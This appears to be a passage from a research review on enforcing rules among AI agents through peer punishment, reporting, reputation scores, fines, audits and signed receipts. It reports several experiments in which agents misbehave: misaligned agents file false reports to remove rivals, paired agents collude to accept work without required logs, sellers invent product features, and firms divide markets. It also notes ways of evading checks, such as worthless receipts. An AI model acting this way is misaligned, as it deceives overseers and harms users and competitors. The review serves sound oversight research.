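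| Players | Average contribution | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 36.95 |
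| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.83 |

The top four conventional models contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, and the reasoning models contributed 27% to 63%. One o1-mini agent wrote that, with no sanctions to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

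Llama-3.3-70B matched the human contribution rate almost without punishing anyone. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse, and GPT-4o essentially never punished. The possibility of sanctions may still have influenced contributions, since a Llama agent mentioned that contributing could affect how others rewarded or punished it. But these groups contained few free-riders, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the same models would respond to a determined one.

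Where models did punish, they substantially reduced earnings. Each punishment token destroys four tokens in total, the one spent and the three removed. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had punished. It earned 36.95, less than if everyone had kept their tokens and punished nobody. The gap between 47.5 and 36.95 equals the loss from two to three punishment tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o-mini also contributed more than GPT-4o and earned less.

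The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these results can support. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences in OpenAI's training. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and the other configurations five times.

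Later work further weakens the link between extended reasoning and free-riding. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected with and without extended reasoning, although the prompts told models to maximise their own points. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) limited replies to 800 tokens, which leaves little room for extended reasoning, and still found heavy free-riding. In groups without messages or a manager, Grok 3 contributed anything in only 16% of decisions, and Qwen Plus never did.

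### When the option to punish doesn't help

Teo compared the same public goods game with and without punishment, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The game followed the human version closely, with 24 groups of four, ten rounds and 20 tokens each. In the punishment condition, an agent could assign up to ten points to each of the other group members. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

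The last column below shows how much more punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed. A positive number means that agents who contributed more tended to receive more punishment.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
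| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | |

Part of the difference comes from how contributions changed without punishment. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, so punishment could help by stopping the decline. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, but the models still left between 22% and 60% of the tokens out of the pot in the final round, so punishment could have raised their contributions substantially.

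Bad targeting explains some of the failure. At three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more received more punishment. Revenge doesn't seem to be the reason, because the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. At 1.5B and 14B, the pattern also appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished. At 7B it was reversed in the first round, and Teo cautions that these targeting results are unstable.

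The 32B model punished the right agents. If Teo counted punishment in points worth three tokens each, contributing one more token cost only 0.6 tokens and avoided a loss of about 0.75. Contributing more would then have paid, yet contributions did not rise. Teo attributes this to the models settling on a level of cooperation that they associate with this kind of game and not revising it as play goes on. The 32B model did not adjust to others from round to round, but in a separate test it did so about as much as people do when the prompt stated the others' average contribution.

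A simpler explanation is that agents may not have known they could be punished when they chose their contributions. The contribution prompts in Teo's appendix describe the pot but never mention that others may punish afterwards. If agents received no other notice, the experiment would not have tested deterrence.

Teo also tested whether models react to the word "punishment" itself by giving the same sanction four names. With the 14B model, final contributions were 10.70 under "punishment", 10.29 under "deduction", 7.73 under "fee" and 5.92 under "points". With the 7B model, contributions were highest under "fee", at 16.03, and lowest under "punishment", at 12.57. No label consistently did better, and Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not its name, depressed contributions. But the label appears only in the prompt for the agent that punishes, so the test doesn't measure how a potential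 free-rider would react to the word.

At three of the four model sizes tested, changing the label affected contributions more than adding punishment had. With the 7B model and the label "fee", punishment would have appeared to help slightly. The small negative changes in the table are therefore weak evidence that punishment does harm. However, no label produced anything like the human gain of 12. Teo's software also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than it recorded.

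Other models also start like people and then diverge. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models in several classic games. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to the human average, but none matched people's final contributions. Irrelevant details sometimes affected the results. For example, listing two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf considers such simulations good enough only for exploratory claims.

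In the marketplace that Ng and Shen simulated, agents that could pay to punish one another earned far less than agents that could only send messages, even before any saboteurs arrived. This also suggests that peer punishment can do harm, though the study did not compare the agents with humans.

### Reporting a competitor

An agent gives up less by reporting than by punishing when someone else imposes the penalty. It can even gain from reporting, because a report may remove a competitor. Agents therefore have a reason to report even if they don't care about the group, but they gain just as much from a false report as from a true one.

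Ye and Steinhardt studied this in three simulated environments:

- **A social network:** Agents advertised products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts. Each vote was worth one point. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, banned deceptive claims and discriminatory content.
- **A chatbot market:** Two agents answered the same request, and the one that more simulated users preferred won a point. The rules banned harmful content and breaches of privacy, among other things.
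- **A fishery:** Agents decided how many fish to take from a shared lake whose stock grew back more slowly when they overfished. The rules required sustainable practices and honest reporting of catches.

Each run lasted 15 rounds, and half the agents were misaligned. In the main condition, the misaligned agents were the copies trained on bad advice and insecure code, and the rest were trained on good advice and secure code. All agents received the rules and could report one another. Under the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removed its target, which earned nothing for the rest of the run.

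On the social network and in the chatbot market, the misaligned agents filed far more false reports than the others, although nothing in their training concerned reporting. Some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. The mechanism removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as violators.

In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. An agent competing for votes gains from removing any rival, whether or not that rival follows the rules, whereas an agent that overfishes directly reduces everyone else's catch. A software registry could resemble either case. Its members lose when someone publishes unchecked packages, which gives them a reason to report accurately. If they compete for the same users, they also gain by accusing careful publishers.

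Agents can behave even worse when their operators simply want to win. Ye and Steinhardt also tested agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs but did not mention reports. In the fishery, these agents filed so many false reports that most participants were gone within three rounds. Other prompts hinted that agents should abuse the reporting system or openly told them to.

The main result held when Ye and Steinhardt replaced the underlying model, Qwen3-Next-80B, with GPT-OSS-120B. More training on bad data led to more false reports, while the number of competitors made no clear difference.

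### Scoring the reporters

One improvement is to check reports before acting on them. In the Checked mechanism, a very small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if the violation looks clear. False reports then usually fail, but the reporter can file another in the next round without penalty. Backfire, a stricter version, removes the reporter when the check rejects its report. This deters abuse but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false accusations.

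Ye and Steinhardt's other two mechanisms keep a reliability score for each reporter. In the first, RepVote, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the check confirmed and f the number it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3. When it reports someone, the system adds its score to the accused agent's suspicion total, and a check takes place once that total reaches 2/3. A single report from a newcomer is therefore enough. If the check confirms the violation, the reporter's score rises to 3/4. If not, it falls to 1/2, and the agent's next report leads to a check only if someone else reports the same target. After each check, the suspicion total returns to zero.

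A patient agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its score stays above 2/3 in the long run. EscRepVote, the second mechanism, prevents this by making each false report count for more than the last. The first false report adds 3 to the score's denominator, the second adds 6, and the third adds 9. With no confirmed reports, a newcomer's score drops from 2/3 to 1/3, then 1/6, then about 0.10.

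The next table shows how many confirmed reports an agent needs to return to 2/3. The middle column is for a variant in which every false report counts three times.

| Rejected reports | RepVote | Triple weight | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

Under RepVote, an agent could file 100 false reports out of 300 and still end with a score of at least 2/3. It could file 42 if false reports counted triple, and only nine under EscRepVote.

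To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked two rates over the 15 rounds. The true removal rate is the share of violators that a mechanism removes, and the false removal rate is the share of rule-abiding agents that it removes. They plotted the first against the second and scored each mechanism by dividing the area under its curve by the area that random removal would produce, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The first three columns of figures below are for the agents trained on bad data, and the last is each mechanism's worst result across all twelve combinations of environment and misaligned agent.

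| Mechanism | Social network | Chatbot market | Fishery | Worst of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

At the same true removal rate, the best mechanism had half the false removal rate of immediate removal. EscRepVote ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve settings. In eight of them, it also used less compute for checks than Checked did, because the system ignored reports from agents with low scores.

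Backfire's results varied most. It did best when the prompts openly told agents to abuse reporting, because every rejected report exposed a bad agent, which was then removed. But it did worse than chance in the chatbot market with agents trained on bad data. On the social network, with agents told only to win, it ended with the same true removal rate as EscRepVote but about twice the false removal rate.

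Small differences between mechanisms may be noise. In a separate test of EscRepVote with half as many runs, one chatbot setting scored 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 when the weight on false reports was 3, 5 and 7, respectively. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this variation to chance. The evidence for checking reports at all is stronger, since doing so beat immediate removal in eleven of twelve settings and tied with it in the other.

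EscRepVote limits the harm false reporters can do but barely deters them. An agent with a ruined score loses its influence over others but keeps earning as before, unless someone reports it for breaking a rule. An operator would therefore lose little by letting its agent file false reports. Making agents forfeit a stake after repeated false reports could add a penalty.

The escalating penalty also means that any reporter that keeps making occasional mistakes eventually loses its influence, though 15 rounds are too short to show this. Suppose the check rejects one in twenty of an honest agent's reports, evenly spaced. The agent's score first falls below 2/3 around its 120th report and stays below 2/3 after its 140th. A registry that runs for years would need to let old mistakes expire, or its most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence.

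Ye and Steinhardt also didn't test attacks on the checking model itself. An agent that can make a violation look harmless to that model would escape removal and lower the score of whoever reported it.

### Would agents set up enforcement themselves?

Ye and Steinhardt designed the reporting rules themselves, but agents that write their own rules seem unlikely to include punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents running GPT-OSS-120B proposed and voted on rules in a public goods game, a trading market and a resource-gathering grid world. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another. An automated search for good rules, run in advance, did find that agents in the public goods game should contribute all ten tokens and spend one token on punishing anyone who contributes less.

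Groups with the rules from the search scored 0.472 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups without rules. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, groups that wrote their own rules adapted and scored 0.536, while groups with the fixed rules from the search still had to contribute and punish, and scored 0.477.

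Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. But the agents did propose penalties, such as a 5% charge for contributing too little. They avoided only penalties that the punisher has to pay for. They had good reason to, since an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds and spending tokens on punishment brought an agent closer to elimination. Also, only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game, where paying to punish was an explicit option.

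Getting a law approved can be harder than writing it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents in a simulated fishery wrote laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and showed voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved, the law took effect automatically, so no individual agent had to give up anything to enforce it. Across eight models and 2,171 proposals, agents approved 35.4% of catch limits but only 1.6% of laws whose preview named an agent to be expelled.

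To find out why, Rehm put the same expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when it would remove a named agent at once, and 55% when it would remove an agent only in a later crisis and the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. Self-interest also affected the votes. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but 3% when the preview named Qwen's own agent.

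Expulsion in this fishery was often a way to reduce the number of agents living off the lake, so agents were not simply refusing to punish cheats. Still, a registry that wants its members to approve an exclusion rule would probably do better to ask them before anyone has broken it.

A group can also give one member the job of punishing. Seyedin and colleagues had five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds, and a manager could spend its own tokens to reward or punish the others. With a manager, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100%, and Qwen's rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%. Qwen kept breaking promises about how much it would contribute.

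These figures overstate the manager's effect, because groups with a manager could also exchange messages. In separate runs with messages but no manager, Grok reached 95% cooperation and Qwen 62%. Comparing mixed groups isolates the manager's effect better, because all of them could exchange messages. These groups cooperated 99% to 100% of the time with an elected manager. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every group that included Qwen and 0.5 points lower in the one that didn't. These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a group can reach 100% even if its members contribute little.

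Elections did little to keep managers accountable. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 8.3% of elections. When Seyedin and colleagues introduced a salary of five tokens a round, enough to cover some of the cost of punishing, agents from every model except GPT-4o made private deals to win or keep the job. Groups with a fixed manager cooperated most, followed by those with elected managers and then those with rotating managers.

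## Experiments on penalties imposed by a platform or auditor

Agents lose some of their own payoff when they punish one another, and they may report one another to get rid of a rival. A platform or outside auditor has less reason to withhold penalties or lie, so experiments with a central enforcer come closer to measuring the effect of the penalty itself.

### Accepting work without the required log

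*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports what is probably the closest test of whether a penalty stops agents from skipping a required check. Two agents each examined a short program for bugs and then judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only on the basis of the partner's complete raw log, a record of every tool call. These logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent could send only two messages of 200 characters per episode. Agents therefore couldn't send a complete log, and could comply only by rejecting the work.

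An agent earned 10 points if it judged its partner's work correctly and another 10 if the partner judged the agent's work correctly. Accepting therefore usually earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, then continued each pair's saved history under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

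| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 points deducted per breach, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10 points deducted, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards end, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One partner replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
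| One partner replaced, rewards end | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, rewards end | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained deduction had no significant effect on any model. When a message also named the violation after each breach, GPT-6-Luna broke the rule less often in all 15 histories, but the other two models still broke it in more than 80% of episodes.

The deduction may have been too small. An agent that accepted correct work gained 10 points for the right verdict and lost 10 to the audit, while one that rejected the same work got 0. This only just meets the deterrence condition, even though the auditor caught every breach. If one piece of work in twenty is faulty, rejecting earns an agent only 1 point more per episode on average. A pair of agents still scored more by breaking the rule, because two that accepted each other's correct work kept 10 points each after the deduction, while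 two that rejected it got 0. The experiment therefore can't show how agents would have behaved if breaking the rule had been clearly unprofitable.

Ending the rewards didn't stop the breaches either, although pairs that had never received rewards never broke the rule together. Replacing one partner and ending the rewards did stop joint breaches, because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When rewards continued, the new pair broke the rule together at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. The same happened in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran a different model. Suspending one offender may therefore achieve little if its partners keep the same habits and incentives.

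The most reliable remedy was to make compliance possible. Cahyono planted faulty work and told agents that complete logs could now get through. The agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, even though every agent had a history of accepting work without the log. Before raising a fine, a registry should therefore find out whether agents can carry out the check with the time and tools they have.

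The experiment is also limited evidence about ordinary cheating because the rule was impossible to follow. An agent that can't get the log is in a different position from one that could run a security check but would rather save the money. Cahyono also continued only pairs that had already broken the rule, so the results don't show whether a penalty would prevent a first violation. The task mattered as well. In a pilot with database searches and five GPT-6-Luna histories, joint breaches occurred in 1 of 20 episodes with the audit message, compared with 11 of 20 without a penalty.

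### Fines compared with a written ban

*Institutional AI* tested larger penalties in a simulated Cournot market with two firms and two products. Each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could profit at their customers' expense by dividing the market, each leaving one product largely to the other. Language models ran the firms in six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs per condition.

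In the first condition, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and dividing the market. The third used a governance graph, which is a published, machine-readable list of the standings a firm can have and the events that move it between them. A firm that appeared to be dividing the market was first warned, then fined 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended. It could regain good standing by making both products. A simple program checked for violations using fixed thresholds, without a language model.

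| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score, GPT-5 Mini only | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, Grok-4 Fast only | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written ban reduced collusion for Grok-4 Fast but seemed to increase it for GPT-5 Mini, while the governance graph reduced it in all six combinations. The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension, and the program issued 427 fines, almost five per run. Most firms apparently changed course only after the program acted against them, if at all.

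It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Under the governance graph, each firm also received a notice every round with its own and its rival's standing and advice to diversify its production. Firms under the written ban knew that dividing the market was forbidden but got no such feedback. A condition with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The lack of such a condition is more serious given Cahyono's results, in which the explanation had a larger effect than the deduction.

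The collusion score also measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's market is, both of which the program monitored and punished. A firm could improve its score by making some of both products without competing much harder on price. The firms' combined profit fell from 79,829 without rules to 66,815 under the governance graph, but the fines caused some of this drop, so it doesn't measure how much customers gained.

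### When the platform sees only complaints

The enforcers in these two experiments had accurate records of what the agents had done. A marketplace often can't tell whether a coat is waterproof and has to rely on buyers' complaints, which are sometimes mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with language-model sellers that wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Even when competing sellers were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the competitive pressure.

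In their design, each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which the seller sees as a star rating and which affects its sales. If D is the seller's complaint rate in a round, the seller's reputation drops by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The tolerance τ, about 0.075 in the simulation, protects honest sellers, because complaints up to that rate are not penalized. The platform sets τ slightly above the lowest observed complaint rates, assuming that these belong to honest sellers. If most sellers lied, this estimate could be too high.

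The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when it misleads them. With λ at 3.6 and a complaint rate of 0.175, the penalty is 0.10c for a seller with no reputation and 0.46c for a seller with a perfect one. A platform can't observe how many misled buyers stay silent, so the value of λ rests on an assumption about how trust affects complaints.

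Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without a tolerance and 96% under three established methods of scoring reputation. However, Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational seller could lie just enough to stay below the tolerance, causing a consumer harm of 0.023, or 0.125 if mistaken complaints were four times as common. Language models instructed to do this lied far too much and lost their reputation, but an operator could write a simple program that calculates better.

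The penalty depends on a seller noticing that lying reduces its sales, and language models mostly didn't notice. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving sellers a generic note to reflect, which didn't mention reputation, penalties or honesty. Sellers that received the note lied roughly as much with the penalty as without it.

A different note, meant for agents that don't work out their best response, appeared only after a seller's rating had fallen. It reminded the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. When sellers kept this lesson in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that lied most. It fell by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which lied less to begin with. Without the memory, sellers stopped lying when their rating dropped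 and started again when it recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest, because sellers that could lie without losing reputation never saw the note and went on lying. But they report no group that saw the note at the same times without facing a penalty. They also mention that showing the note every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note's wording alone can therefore change behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show how much the loss of sales added to that effect.

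The note is also part of the seller's own instructions, so an operator that profits from false claims could delete it and leave its agent as unresponsive as before. The lower rating would still reduce that agent's sales, which would limit how many buyers it misled. Johnson calls this containment, and it works without the operator's cooperation.

### Random audits of a few claims

An enforcer that can verify only some claims can choose which ones to check at random. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested this with two agents running GPT-4.1, a trader that proposed financial positions and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The trader could attach four claims in a fixed format, stating its purpose, its confidence, and whether two risk measures were within their limits. With a set audit rate, the manager checked one to four of these claims, chosen at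 random.

The claims helped compliant traders in borderline cases. Without them, the manager approved about 9% of acceptable borderline proposals when it never audited and none when it audited every time. With them, it approved at least 96% at every audit rate. At most about 1% of approved proposals broke a limit. Structured receipts might similarly let a cautious registry accept unusual but safe packages that it would otherwise block.

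Checking a single claim worked about as well as checking all four, with violations in 0.6% and 1.0% of approvals, respectively. Bańka and Chudziak take this as a sign that the fear of spot checks kept the trader honest, but lying had a positive expected payoff, which suggests another explanation. The trader gained 1 from an approved violation and lost 2 from a detected one. At an audit rate of 0.3, with one of four claims checked, a single false claim had a 7.5% chance of detection, so a lie would have earned 0.925 × 1 − 0.075 × 2 = 0.775 on average. With all four claims checked, it would still have earned 0.1.

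The trader rarely got a violation approved, although lying would have been profitable. The rate was also below 1% when the manager never audited. Doubling the gain and halving the penalty raised it only from 0.2% to 0.4%. GPT-4.1 may have been unwilling to lie in this setting, or it may not have worked out that lying was profitable. Either way, the results don't show that rare audits would restrain an agent whose operator told it to lie. The experiment also used only one model, one-off encounters, and error-free audits.

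### Rewards for confessing

Agents that break a rule together can be hard to catch because each can vouch for the other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes leniency for AI agents, meaning immunity for the first to confess. This gives an agent a reason to confess before another does.

A reward for exposing others also makes false accusations attractive. In the registry, each member of a pact to skip checks could expect 90 in future savings. Suppose an investigation confirms 80% of true accusations and 5% of false ones. With a reward of 100 per confirmed accusation, a false accuser would expect to gain 5 per attempt, while an honest informer would expect only 80, less than the 90 it gives up. Raising the reward to 116 and requiring a deposit of 6.5, which accusers forfeit if the investigation clears the accused, would make honest reports worthwhile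 and false ones unprofitable. An honest informer would expect 0.8 × 116 − 0.2 × 6.5 = 91.5, and a false accuser would expect 0.05 × 116 − 0.95 × 6.5, a loss of about 0.4.

If removing a rival were worth another 50 to the false accuser, however, the deposit would have to rise to about 8.8. The reward also exceeds the fine of 106.7, so two operators could stage a violation, have one report the other, and share the profit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns that agents could take turns colluding and reporting in this way. A registry could prevent this by capping the reward at the amount the accused pays.

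Verifying the accusations may also take substantial resources. Human informers can provide emails and documents, while an AI agent may offer only a summary or a probability. An agent that learned to collude through training may have no representation of the collusion to report. Others may also retaliate against agents that confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes a remedy that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for software that sets prices. A platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to lower its price if the others retaliate by lowering theirs. Sellers should then compete to be first, so in theory the platform never has to pay.

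An agent that confesses to skipping a check accuses nobody else, so confession is easier to reward. If the registry raised its fine to 200, an unreported skip would cost 16 on average at an audit rate of 0.1. Agents that had skipped a check would then do better to confess if the charge for confessing were below 16. If the charge were also above 9, deliberately skipping a check and then confessing would still be worse than complying. A charge of 12, for example, would encourage operators to report accidental skips without making deliberate ones profitable.

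One of Cahyono's pilots gives a small hint of how agents might respond. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner's complete log had arrived and told them that the partner would lose 10 points if they answered "no". Agents with a history of breaking the rule together answered truthfully all 60 times. However, they lost nothing by telling the truth, and no operator had told them to hide anything.

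### Being told of a penalty, or being trained under one

The language models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same throughout these experiments. Any changes in their behaviour came from text they had read, such as a notice, a warning or a record of earlier rounds, and can disappear when that text is removed. In Cahyono's experiment, erasing the agents' memories immediately ended their habit of accepting without the log, and would presumably also remove the effect of an audit message.

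Agents told about a penalty don't always change their behavior. Yang and colleagues added a warning about lost reputation to the prompts of sellers under pressure to win. The share of false features fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama. In another test, a reminder every round that lying reduces reputation and sales led sellers to reason about correcting themselves, yet about half of the features they added were still false. A note shown only after a seller's reputation had dropped lowered that share to between 6% and 31%.

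A penalty during training changes the agent itself, even if the agent never reads about it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues of pricing programs that use Q-learning, a method that updates the estimated value of each action after every reward. Without a penalty, the programs learned to collude. When the researchers added a penalty for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and at high penalties it almost vanished. The programs couldn't understand a threat, but they learned that high prices earned them less.

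A registry doesn't train its members' agents, so it can't build penalties into their training directly. It can only penalize violations, and those penalties affect training only if operators or developers take them into account. *Institutional AI* suggests using records of warnings and fines to train language models, but doesn't test this.

Penalties can also work by selection, without any agent changing its behaviour. Suppose operators choose between a model that always runs the registry's check and one that never does. With an audit rate of 0.1 and a fine of 200, the model that skips the check earns 7 less per round on average, so operators should gradually abandon it. Tewolde and colleagues found that this kind of selection can produce nearly full cooperation under a contract or a mediator.

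Selection may be slow if fines are rare. The registry fines the skipping model in only 8% of rounds, so that model's earnings vary widely. An operator that compared the two models by earnings alone would need about 250 rounds before the average difference exceeded twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If the registry instead audited every package and fined each failure 20, the average difference would still be 7, but about seven rounds would be enough. Rare, heavy fines may therefore deter operators that read the rules and calculate their expected earnings, but provide very little information to operators that learn from results.

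Training and selection favour whatever avoids the penalty, including violations that auditors miss. If auditors accept the receipt from a security evaluation run on an empty file, a model that cheats this way will earn more than an honest one. Operators will tend to choose it, even if none of them intend to cheat. The fines would then increase the share of agents that produce worthless receipts.

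## Technical tests of receipts, logs and log audits

Whether an operator can get away with a worthless receipt depends on what the receipt covers, who signs it and what the registry does when no receipt arrives. Researchers tested designs for all three in 2026, mostly on benchmarks and prepared attacks, and no operator in these tests stood to gain money by cheating.

### How a receipt works

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) specifies a receipt that lists the agent, the type of action, the time and the result (success, error or denial). It also contains separate hashes of the action's input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. A receipt can therefore identify a large input or output without containing it.

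The signer signs the receipt with a private key that the agent doesn't hold. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but producing it requires the private key. The agent therefore can't forge a receipt, and altering one invalidates its signature.

Signatures don't prevent deletion, so the signer sends each receipt to an append-only log. Figuera uses a Merkle tree, which combines the receipts' hashes in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. Independent witnesses sign that final hash. Changing or removing a receipt later would change the final hash, so it would no longer match the one the witnesses signed. To prove that the log contains a receipt, whoever runs the log supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes needed to recompute the final hash from that receipt, about 20 for a log of a million receipts.

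The log also records when each receipt arrived. Someone who steals a signing key can put any date on a forged receipt but can't change its arrival time, so Figuera's rule rejects receipts that arrived after the key was revoked.

Creating and verifying receipts takes little computing. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. These times exclude sending the receipt to a public log, which a service can do after it has answered the agent.

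### One permission check in the registry

Suppose the registry lets an agent replace an existing package only if the person who maintains the package approves. The check could run as follows:

1. The agent sends the package's name and the hash of the new file to a permission server that the registry runs.
2. The maintainer signs in and approves. The server issues a signed grant that states the package, the file's hash, the agent, an expiry time and a single-use number.
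3. The agent submits the file and the grant to the registry's gateway.
4. The gateway computes the file's hash itself and compares it with the one in the grant. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the number before.
5. The gateway marks the number as used, writes a receipt to the log and publishes the package.

*ZeroGate* (2026) and *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) describe gateways of this kind. The gateway in *Cognitive Admission Control* refuses an action whenever it can't confirm a required condition. A crash between the last two operations can still use up a grant without carrying out the action. The receipt therefore proves only that the gateway admitted the package, and a separate record has to show that publication succeeded.

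A permission grant has to refer to the exact file. Zhao (2026) illustrates this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log, the permission server and the mail gateway all record the same recipient and attachment hash, and the server shows that a person approved both before the email was sent. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, the second email violated the firm's policy, even if somebody clicked "confirm". Neither the grant nor the chat confirmation shows whether the person understood what they were approving.

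### Who holds the signing key

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NABAOS, a system that protects users from a language model's mistakes and fabrications. The agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, holds the signing key. If the model requests an email search, for example, the runtime performs it and signs a receipt before the model writes its answer. The runtime can then detect a mismatch if the model reports five emails when the search found three, or cites a search that never took place.

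NABAOS gives rival operators no protection, because an operator that controls the runtime can sign anything. It also signs receipts with a shared secret instead of a private and a public key, so a rival would need the secret to verify a receipt and could then use it to forge one.

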